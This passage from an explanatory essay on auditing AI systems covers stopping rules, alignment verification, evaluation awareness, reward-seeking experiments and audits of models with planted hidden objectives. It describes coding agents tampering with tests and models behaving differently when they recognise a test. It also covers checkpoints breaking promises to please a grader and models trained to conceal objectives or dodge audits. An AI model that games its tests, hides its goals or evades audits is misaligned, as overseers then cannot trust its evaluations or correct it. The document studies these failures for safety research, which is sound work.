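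A version that takes less work treats the documents that reviewers have most recently read as if they were a random sample. It did slightly better in the tests, saving 17% and missing the target less than 1% of the time. Documents near the top of the ranking should be at least as likely to be relevant as those further down, so this sample should, if anything, overestimate how many relevant documents remain. An auditor with a blind spot breaks that assumption, because the cases they pick can be less likely to fail than the ones they leave out.

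### Certifying the stopping point

Lewis and colleagues show that even a random sample can mislead if reviewers use it carelessly. Suppose reviewers label a random sample in advance, find ten relevant documents in it, and stop the search as soon as it has found five of those ten. They might expect 50% recall, but the average is about 45%, because they stop the first time the estimate looks good enough.

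The corrected rule asks for more. With r relevant documents in the sample and a recall target t, the reviewers stop when the search has found j of them, where j is the smallest number that satisfies

P(X < j) ≥ 95%, where X ~ Binomial(r, t).

For 80% recall, reviewers have to find all 14 documents in a sample of 14 relevant ones, 45 of 50, or 380 of 457. A search that had reached only 80% of the relevant documents would include all 14 with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Small samples often add more work than they save, because reviewers have to keep going until they find the most obscure document in the sample. In one category, the worst case in 100 repetitions took 14 times as much reviewing with 14 sample documents as with 30.

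Collecting the sample requires reviewing many documents when relevant ones are rare. If the coding agent tampers in 0.45% of tasks, an auditor would have to review about 3,100 random tasks to find 14 examples of tampering.

Reviewers also commonly wait until a heuristic suggests they are finished, then sample the unread documents and stop if none is relevant. If some are, they use the sample to update the ranking, continue reading and later draw a new sample. Lewis and colleagues point out that this repeats a test until it succeeds. If about 2% of a large unread pile is relevant throughout, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no relevant documents, but the chance that at least one of ten such samples contains none is 76%. An oversight loop that ends at the first clean audit has the same weakness.

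High recall isn't always necessary. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) studies reviews of medical tests where the reader only wants to know whether a test's accuracy is above or below some threshold. One of its rules is to stop when the 95% interval around the current estimate no longer includes the threshold. For false-positive rates, this led to the same decision as the full evidence in 97% of 135 cases after finding only 31% of the relevant studies. For sensitivity (the share of true cases a test detects), agreement was 92.6%, while an existing heuristic saved as much reading with 98.1% agreement. An auditor who only wants to know whether the coding agent's failure rate exceeds 1% can similarly stop without finding every failure, though stopping then wouldn't support a claim that no failure mode remains.

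Readers often can't tell which stopping rule a review used. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, 57 of 96 reviews that let software exclude studies didn't report their stopping criterion.

### Nine rounds of audit and repair

Auditors of AI systems use similar rules. *AURA*, a method by Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) for checking an AI judge against human verdicts, stops when its estimates and the set of human-checked examples become stable. Other methods repeat audits until one finds nothing.

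*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) records one such audit in unusual detail. The audited system consists of seven AI agents that process software tickets and pass data to each other. The audit checked the agents' written instructions, 7,152 lines in eight files, for contradictions and outdated references. Anthropic's Claude models had written the instructions and also audited them. After each round, Calboreanu fixed the defects and ran another.

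| Round | Files read together | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |

The loop ended at round 9, the first clean pass over all eight files. The number of defects found per round fell overall, but a low count did not reliably show that the work was nearly done. Stopping after round 4, which found only two defects, would have missed the 14 found later. Some of those may have been new, since repairs can create defects. In round 5, removing a setting made an entry in the change history wrong.

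The scope of the audit also changed. An auditor who reads one file at a time can't see that two files are inconsistent, and all five mismatches between agents' data formats were found in round 4 or later. The most serious was found in round 8. One agent labelled a field "priority_score" while the next expected "fix_priority", which could have disrupted ticket sorting without producing an error message. Two earlier passes over all eight files had missed it, unless a repair introduced it in the meantime. Only the last four counts (1, 4, 1 and 0) come from audits of the same scope, so any claim of convergence rests on a short series.

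Calboreanu recommends that future audits require two consecutive clean passes, and says that a clean pass shows internal consistency under the audit's checklist, not correctness.

### One clean pass or two

The value of a second pass depends on why the first one might have missed something. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one defect remains, and an auditor has a 50% chance of missing it if it does. If no defect remains, every pass is clean.

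If each pass has a 0.5 probability of missing a remaining defect, and the misses are independent, two passes both miss it with probability 0.25. By Bayes' rule, an initial 50% chance that a defect remains falls to 33% after one clean pass and 20% after two.

Now suppose the auditor always catches half of the possible defects and never catches the other half. The probability of missing a defect drawn at random is still 0.5, so the first clean pass has the same effect as before. A second clean pass has no effect, because every later pass will miss any defect that the first one missed.

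| Clean passes in a row | Chance a defect remains, independent misses | Chance a defect remains, same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |

Both patterns appeared when Calboreanu planted five defects in a small set of instructions and had models from four companies each audit it three times. Claude missed a mismatch between two files in one of its three runs, so a second pass would probably catch it. xAI's Grok missed an outdated reference in all three runs, while the other three models found it every time. For that defect, one pass by a different model would help more than any number of further passes by Grok. Using several models helps only to the extent that they miss different defects, and five planted defects are too few to show how often that happens.

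### Shrinking a list of hypotheses

An auditor can stop with a guarantee about the system itself, but only under a strong assumption. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) treats an audit as active learning over a list of hypotheses about how the system behaves. The auditor picks the query that will eliminate the most hypotheses in the worst case, removes those that conflict with the answer, and stops when all the remaining ones agree on the property of interest, even if it is still unclear which of them is true.

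For the coding agent, the list might contain four rules: it never tampers, it tampers when a test is faulty, it tampers in data-migration jobs, or it tampers in both situations. If the agent always follows its rule, the auditor can learn whether it ever tampers from one query, a data-migration job with a faulty test. If the agent tampers, the three tampering rules remain; otherwise, only the first rule remains.

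By comparison, random testing needs on the order of (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) queries to detect a property that appears in a share ε of cases, with a chance δ of missing it. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 300 queries, the same as the rule of three gives. The reduction from 300 queries to one comes entirely from the auditor's list of hypotheses. If the agent tampers only when a job is close to its deadline, and that possibility isn't on the list, the honest answer eliminates every hypothesis except a false one, and the auditor stops with complete confidence in the wrong conclusion.

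Yadav and colleagues also require the property to be testable, meaning two systems that give the same answer to every possible query cannot differ in that property.

### Out of defects or out of ideas

When a search stops finding defects, there may be none left, or the auditor may have run out of ideas. The record of the search can look the same in both cases.

Suppose an auditor finds that the coding agent edits test files, and the company trains it to stop. The auditor then writes 200 variations on the scenarios that exposed the problem and finds no tampering. The agent may now be honest, or it may change settings to keep the tests from running in 1.5% of customers' tasks but have no reason to do so in any of the auditor's scenarios. More scenarios of the same kind would reveal no problem in either case. A Good-Turing estimate based on these scenarios has the same limitation, because it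 concerns only what this auditor would find by continuing in the same way.

A random check outside the search can distinguish the two. If the company draws 300 tasks at random from customers' work, an agent that tampers with settings in 1.5% of such tasks has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in the sample. The check works only if whoever judges the runs can recognise this kind of tampering. A judge that looks only for edited test files would miss it. With only 300 tasks, the check could also miss much rarer tampering.

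If the random check finds tampering, the company can use those tasks to repair the agent but needs a new sample for the next check. To avoid testing until one sample happens to be clean, it can divide the 5% risk of a false pass among the checks, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and halving the allowance for each later check. Ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 368 clean tasks on the first check, 437 on the second and 505 on the third. An e-process restarted for each repaired version would need higher thresholds for the same reason.

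## Objectives that pass the same audit

A random sample of customers' jobs can show that the coding agent rarely tampers. The objective claim, that the agent aims at the working software the customer asked for, is harder to support. Suppose an audit includes jobs with a faulty test, where tampering is the only way to get the work accepted, and let G be the most the agent could gain by tampering in any of these jobs. If the agent never tampers, its aversion to tampering must outweigh G. But an agent that would tamper only for a gain above 2G also passes, as does one that would never tamper for any gain. Both produce the same log, and they behave differently only when tampering on a customer's job would gain the agent more than 2G.

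The original 300 scenarios show even less about the agent's aversion. All of them had an honest solution, so tampering could only save the agent effort.

More scenarios of the same size don't help much either. A consistent agent that refuses a gain of 10 will also refuse a gain of 5, so in an audit with gains up to 10, only the scenario with the largest gain limits how weak the aversion could be. The others still count towards a bound on the failure rate.

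### Each answer as a cut

Researchers usually describe an objective as a reward function, which gives every outcome a score. The simplest kind is linear:

R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ...

Here φ lists the features of an outcome and w gives each feature a weight. For the coding agent, let φ₁ be the value of the work accepted and φ₂ the number of tests tampered with. In a job worth 10 with a faulty test, refusing has features (0, 0) and tampering has features (10, 1). If the agent refuses, its weights must satisfy

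10w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0.

On a graph with one axis for each weight, the weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a straight line through the origin. In general, choosing a over b implies that w · (φ(a) − φ(b)) ≥ 0, which limits the weights to one half of the space of possible weights (a half-space). Each further answer can rule out more of the remaining weights.

The cuts never narrow the weights to one set, because doubling all the weights leaves every choice unchanged. That ambiguity is harmless, but the ratio between the weights is also ambiguous, which is harmful. After the refusal at 10, an agent that likes finishing jobs could have an aversion to tampering of 10, 20 or 1,000 times w₁.

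### Consistent and aligned reward sets

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions are compatible with a given policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions in every situation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call these the consistent reward set. If OPT(R) is the set of all policies that are optimal under R, then

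CRS(π) = {R : π is in OPT(R)}.

This set is too generous for an audit. It always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when nothing matters. An agent with that objective might refuse to tamper today and tamper tomorrow. Brown and colleagues therefore define a stricter set. If R is the customer's reward function, the aligned reward set is

ARS(R) = {R′ : every policy in OPT(R′) is also in OPT(R)}.

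Suppose the customer's weights are 1 for accepted work and −20 for tampering, and the only faulty-test jobs are worth 10. An agent with weights of 1 and −10 is indifferent between refusing and tampering, so its objective is consistent with refusing but isn't in the aligned set. An agent with weights of 1 and −11 always refuses, so its objective is in the aligned set.

That second agent still gives tampering only about half the weight the customer does. Given a job worth 15, it tampers, although the customer wants it to refuse. Alignment in this sense depends on the environment, so a proof that covers one environment does not establish the claim about the agent's objective.

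For linear rewards, Brown and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for alignment. In every state, each action that is optimal for the customer must score strictly higher under the agent's weights than each action that isn't. The strict inequality excludes indifferent agents, but the condition can also reject an aligned agent. For example, the customer may be happy with either of two honest solutions. An agent that always picks the first will never tamper, but it fails the condition if it ranks the second below tampering.

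### Designing an alignment test

Brown and colleagues wanted the shortest test that would work for any agent. They measure an agent by its value, the total reward it can expect under the customer's reward function, with later rewards discounted. An agent is ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its value is within ε of the best achievable. The design problem is to find the smallest set of questions such that

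- every agent that is not ε-aligned passes with probability at most δ₁;
- every agent that is ε-aligned fails with probability at most δ₂.

These are the false-pass and false-alarm rates of any audit, but "aligned" here covers every state in the environment, including those the test never visits. Exact verification requires ε and δ₁ to be zero. Brown and colleagues prove that this is possible for a rational agent whose reward is linear in k features that the tester also knows, given one of four kinds of access:

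| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed | What the tester does with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 | Check them against the inequalities |
| The agent's reward in single states | At most k | Solve linear equations for the weights |
| The agent's long-run values for states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that can follow an action | Subtract the value of what follows to get the reward, then solve for the weights |
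| The agent's preferences between whole courses of action | Grows only logarithmically with the precision required | Use each preference as a cut |

Some of these tests are very short. In a small grid world with a goal, dry land and water, two preference questions were enough. One checked that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checked that it preferred land to water. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, one six-question test classified every agent correctly. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

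The first three kinds of access require the agent to report its objective truthfully. A language model will answer questions about its objective, but its answer is just another output, and an agent that aims to pass the audit would presumably give whatever answer passes. Stated preferences have the same weakness.

If the tester can only watch what the agent does, exact verification is impossible in any finite number of observations. Brown and colleagues prove this with an agent that acts at random. If half the available actions are acceptable, the chance that ten observations in the same state all look fine is 1 in 1,024. More observations reduce that chance but never to zero.

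The impossibility holds only when the tolerance for misbehavior is zero. With a tolerance ε above zero, an agent counts as misaligned only if it misbehaves often enough to harm the customer by more than ε, and observations can bound that harm. On random grid worlds, the best of three rules for choosing which states to observe came close to perfect accuracy.

### Two environments that cover all the others

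The customer wants an agent whose objective also works in new environments. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two test environments to verify this, even if the reward isn't linear.

The tester first rescales the customer's reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose working software scores 1, tampered tests score 0, and an honest report that the job can't be done scores 0.7. In each test environment, the agent can stay in its current state or gamble between the best and worst states. In the first, the gamble has a 65% chance of working software and a 35% chance of tampered tests. The customer would keep the honest report, since its score of 0.7 is higher than the gamble's expected score of 0.65. In the second, the chance of working software is 75%, so the customer would gamble.

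An agent that makes both choices gives the honest report a value between 0.65 and 0.75 on the same scale. The tester sets up similar gambles for every other state. If the agent chooses as the customer would in every gamble, its rescaled reward is within 0.05 of the customer's in every state. In any environment with the same states and reward, the agent then loses at most a tenth of the range between the best and worst possible totals.

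The count of two environments is a little misleading, because the agent has to supply its choice in every state of both. With a million states in each, that means two million choices. The rescaling also assumes that the agent cares about something, since an agent indifferent to everything could pass by luck.

### When the assumptions fail

All the exact results assume a rational agent, which always takes an action with the highest value under one fixed reward function. Without this assumption, a choice in one situation implies nothing about choices in another. Language models often don't behave this way. Larsen found that the same model gave different kinds of response to the same prompt. Brown and colleagues suggest asking only about pairs of outcomes that differ in value by at least ε, which tolerates small mistakes but doesn't help with an agent that has no stable objective.

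The linear tests also assume that the tester knows which features the agent cares about. If the list of features leaves out deadlines, the tester will miss an agent that tampers only when a deadline is close, just as they would if the list of hypotheses left them out. Brown and colleagues argue that the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a neural network can learn complex features and robots can ask for a new feature when they can't explain a person's input. This helps a robot learn what the person cares about, but an auditor has to find out what the agent cares about.

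The two-environment test doesn't need linear features, but it needs a tester who can list every state and offer any gamble. A company can't offer its agent unsupervised control of a customer's systems as a test. It can only simulate the offer, which brings back the problem of gains larger than G. The agent may also choose differently in a simulation, in which case whether it is being tested is a feature of the situation that the tester can't remove.

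### Tracking a distribution over objectives

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, relax the rationality assumption by treating each choice as evidence instead of a hard cut. If two texts differ in their features by Δφ, the probability that a model with weights w prefers the first is

σ(α w · Δφ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and α sets how reliably the model picks the text with the higher reward. The auditor starts with a broad distribution over possible weights and updates it as choices come in.

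Bou and colleagues tested this on language models with up to about a billion parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, so they knew the true objective. They then compared short continuations of the same prompts from the trained and original models. The features were the model's internal representations of the text. The auditor worked in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round had reached.

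For Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed in every round and its predictions improved. Bou and colleagues also used the inferred reward to train the original model. When trained on the estimate from round 1, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, off-topic text that broke off abruptly. Training on the estimates from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. This is better evidence than the narrowing, because training tends to exploit errors in a reward function. A later version, *The Alignment Auditor* (2026), reports that the method also works for a preference for helpfulness.

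The measure of narrowing can fall even when some weights remain as uncertain as before. Bou and colleagues use the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which tracks the overall volume of plausible weights. Suppose two weights each start with a variance of 1, and the data reduce the first variance to 0.01 but contain no information about the second. The measure falls from 0 to −4.6, although the second weight is no better known. If that weight determines what the agent does near a deadline, the audit has not reduced uncertainty about that behavior.

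A narrow distribution also covers only the objectives in the auditor's model. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards over fixed features are restrictive, and that they used small models, with a classifier in place of human judgment. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the method's uncertainty and how unfamiliar a text was. This is less impressive than it looks, because uncertainty in a linear model tends to grow with distance from the familiar texts.

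The data also couldn't distinguish "write less toxic text" from "get a good score from the classifier". The trained model's reward was the classifier's score, so the two objectives differ only where the classifier makes mistakes.

### The non-identifiability argument

Several papers from 2026 argue that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. An objective is identifiable if no other objective would produce the same distribution of evidence. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that audits of language models fail this condition. The argument has four premises:

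1. The audit covers a finite set of interactions, which is only part of what the system could encounter.
2. The auditor's only evidence is behaviour.
3. The system's behaviour can depend on signs of testing.
4. At least two objectives lead to the same behaviour throughout the audit and to different behaviour somewhere outside it.

Under these premises, both objectives give every possible audit result the same probability, so no way of analysing the results can tell them apart.

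The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from the fourth premise. If two objectives agree on everything the auditor can see, the auditor can't distinguish them. The proof doesn't need the third premise. The agent that began tampering only when the company let it maintain the tests satisfied the other three premises without recognising a test.

The third premise limits what more testing can achieve. If an agent misbehaves only in certain kinds of job, a larger sample of customers' jobs will eventually include some of them. But if the agent behaves differently when it sees signs of testing, more tests may not reveal the misbehaviour, because every one may carry the same signs.

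Santos-Grueiro also puts a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the amount of information that the agent's situation gives it about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units. The probability of any action can then differ between them by at most

√(2I).

If tests and real use look exactly alike, I is zero and the agent must behave the same way in both. If the agent's best guess about which one it is in would be right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. An agent that never tampers in the audit could then tamper in up to 10% of customers' jobs. To lower that to 1%, the auditor would have to make the tests realistic enough that the agent's best guess was right at most 50.5% of the time.

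*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a broader trilemma. No procedure can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), general (covering every possible input and certifying every aligned system) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time) at once, though any two are possible together. An exhaustive proof can be sound and general but takes too long, a proof for a limited range of inputs is not general, and a score from a learned reward model is not sound.

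Part of Agarwal's proof assumes that one system can be aligned and another misaligned even if they respond identically to every possible input, which is a much stronger premise than Santos-Grueiro's. Some of the supporting examples don't show this. In one, game-playing agents learned to run to the end of a level instead of collecting a coin, but they behaved like correctly trained agents only when the coin was at the end. If two coding agents did the same thing in every possible situation, a customer would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

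### Certainty and graded evidence

One could reply that these results rule out certainty but not weaker evidence, and both papers accept this to some extent. Agarwal considers limited or probabilistic assurance still viable, and Santos-Grueiro describes passing a behavioural test as necessary but insufficient evidence of alignment. Developers already make graded claims. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

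The reply is right, but there is a limit to how strong the evidence can be. Suppose an auditor considers three objectives for the coding agent. The first is the intended objective. The second is to get work accepted by any means, and an agent with that objective passes the audit only 5% of the time. An agent with the third behaves perfectly in the audit and tampers elsewhere.

| Objective | Before the audit | After a pass | After unlimited passes |
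|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 60% | 84% | 86% |
| Acceptance by any means | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| Good behaviour only in the audit | 10% | 14% | 14% |

Passing the audit is evidence for the intended objective, mostly because it nearly rules out the second. But it also makes the third more likely, and the odds between the first and third stay at 6 to 1 however often the agent passes. To change those odds, the auditor needs either a different kind of test or knowledge of which objectives training tends to produce. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates that a model of the third kind can exist, but this is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

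Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a more quantitative version of the problem. Suppose a certain kind of situation makes up a share ε of the audit and a larger share δ of real use, and the agent might fail every time it arises. With m random test cases, any estimate of the failure rate in use has a worst-case average error of at least

(δ/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

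If the situation accounts for one in 10,000 audit cases and one in ten of customers' jobs, the error after 300 cases is at least 2.4 percentage points. The auditor would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the situation even once. If the cases were drawn from customers' jobs, about 30 would be enough.

So for ordinary gaps in coverage, better sampling restores the evidence. It can't if the relevant situation is "no sign of a test", which may describe nearly all real use but almost no audits. Srivastava also analyses auditors who can examine a model's internal states, and finds that they can estimate the risk with enough samples and a sufficiently accurate probe. However, those auditors may also sample from real use, so the result can't be attributed to the probe alone.

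### How often models recognise tests

Developers measure evaluation awareness mainly by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. The count is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Some developers therefore also look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity.

In October 2025, Anthropic declined to report full results for one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The set contained many variants of three extreme scenarios, including one that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often said it was being tested. Because the variants were similar, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

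Later cards describe the same problem. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and that these were "not always verbalized".

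Some figures come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They concern a related kind of awareness, the model's awareness of the grader (whatever process scores its output). The table compares them with Apollo's earlier result for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Samples in Apollo's tests that mentioned being evaluated | 41–51%, depending on reasoning setting |
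| Two training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 | Transcripts with reasoning about the grader, in tests designed to bring it out | 30–32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Training episodes with internal signs of grader awareness, where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading | About 5% |

We can't rank the models by these rates, because each rate depends on the tests and the method of detection. But the rates do show that the ability in Santos-Grueiro's third premise is common. Having the ability doesn't mean a model acts on it, and Anthropic found only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. Even a modest effect could matter to a company that wants a tampering rate below 1%.

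### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training changes the model to raise the score. The model might come to aim at what its developers intended, or at whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both objectives lead to the same choices, so an ordinary audit can't distinguish them.

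To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model behaved. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was giving the grader's preferences more weight than the leadership's.

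The opposing preferences are necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style might reasonably assume that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise a conflict stated there as a test. When they tried the method on models trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

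They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

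In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the job and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two late copies came from the same model. An audit would find that the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, while the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing kept it 13% of the time. If the documents changed only the model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues assume, then much of the first copy's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. Before training on the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the second copy, so it would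 have failed an ordinary honesty audit.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by changing the test files, and both were more sensitive to the grader's preferences about coding style than the original models. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned changing test files, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than a single way of cheating.

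The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker in some evaluations. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. For an auditor with a new model, a result that shows no shift is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, so it could mean that the model doesn't aim to please its grader or that it never properly absorbed the new beliefs.

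## How often audits catch a planted objective

Passing an audit is informative only if the audit would probably have caught a hidden objective. Its detection power is the probability that it catches a hidden objective when there is one. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its coding agent has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. Of every 1,000 such agents, 100 have a hidden objective. An audit with a detection power of 75% catches 75 of them and passes the other 25 along with the 900 clean agents, so 2.7% of the agents that pass have a hidden objective. With a detection power of 20%, the figure is 8.2%, only slightly below the original 10%.

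| Detection power | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

False alarms make little difference to these figures. If the audit also failed 10% of clean agents, the 2.7% would rise only to 3.0%. But someone who knows only that the agent passed can't tell which row of the table applies.

### Testability in software

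Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, use a similar concept for software. They define a program's testability as the probability that it fails a test, given that it contains a fault. Testability depends on how testers choose the inputs and how well they recognise errors. If it is τ, a faulty program passes T independent tests with probability (1 − τ)ᵀ, so the detection power of the series is 1 − (1 − τ)ᵀ. If a program has a 10% chance of being fault-free before testing, passing a thousand tests raises that chance to more than 99.9% when τ is 1%, but only to 11% when τ is 0.01%.

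Earlier papers had confused this detection power with the probability that a program is correct. Bertolino and Strigini give a counterexample in which tests catch 95% of faulty programs. Only 200 of the 10,000 programs are perfect, so just 29% of those that pass are perfect.

They also warn developers against raising testability by making faulty programs fail more often, since any fault that gets through testing then does more damage. It is safer to judge outputs better or to check the program's internal state, where an error may be visible even if the output is correct. Auditors who examine an AI model's internal activity hope for the same advantage.

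Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* that a single value for testability is unrealistic, because an assessor knows at most which failure rates are more likely than others. Hidden objectives probably vary in the same way. Suppose an audit would catch half of them 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Its average power is 50%, so a pass lowers the 10% chance of a hidden objective to 5.3%. Nearly all of the remaining chance is of an objective that is hard to catch, so passing a second audit of the same type would lower it only to 4.8%.

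### Four teams and one model

Auditors can measure how often they catch defects by practising on models with known defects, called model organisms. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. (A reward model is an AI that scores another model's outputs during training.) The researchers first gave it invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors, and it exploited the other five without further training. Only the reward models' supposed preferences connected these behaviours, so this is good evidence that the model had an objective and not just a set of habits. The researchers also trained the model not to admit its reasons.

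Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After an initial period, each team received one of the 52 behaviours as a clue and had to explain its cause and find the others. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and their breakthrough came when they found the documents about reward models. One researcher on the fastest team found them in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

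Three successes in four attempts give a 95% interval for the true success rate of about 19% to 99%. If a company initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, a pass would lower it to about 8% if the success rate is 19%, and to about 0.1% if it is 99%. The score is also weak evidence that data access matters, because even if access made no difference, the one team to fail would be the team without data a quarter of the time. How the other teams succeeded is better evidence, but it also limits what the game can show about real audits because, as Anthropic acknowledges, real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

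The teams also knew that something was wrong, and none of them had a clean model to examine, so the game doesn't measure how often audits raise false alarms.

### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent to audit 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. In one behaviour, which resembles the coding agent's tampering, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect, then presents it as a complete solution.

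Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour. They planted it with either documents describing it or example conversations demonstrating it, and then gave the model weaker or stronger training not to confess. The auditing agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
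|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings and the audited model continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations and the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many replies and the audited model finishes them | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
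| Reports from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Ordinary chat rarely revealed that the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented people who worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the model treated them and others. The agent identified the behaviour this way in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confessing.

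The way the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training against confessing. The best tool found 87% and 83% of behaviours in the two groups trained on documents but, by implication, only about 31% in the two trained on demonstrations. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how a model acquired its objective can't tell which of these rates applies.

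*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits (2026)* reports a more extreme case, in which auditors who could only query the models never detected a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served.

Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates are not quite detection powers, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses. An audit that failed any model the agent made a guess about would therefore fail clean models too. The 896 runs with each tool also cover only 14 behaviours. If we count each behaviour as one case, the best tool's 58% is about 8 successes in 14, which is consistent with a true rate between 29% and 82%.

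### Good tools that don't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether the tools' output was enough to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent.

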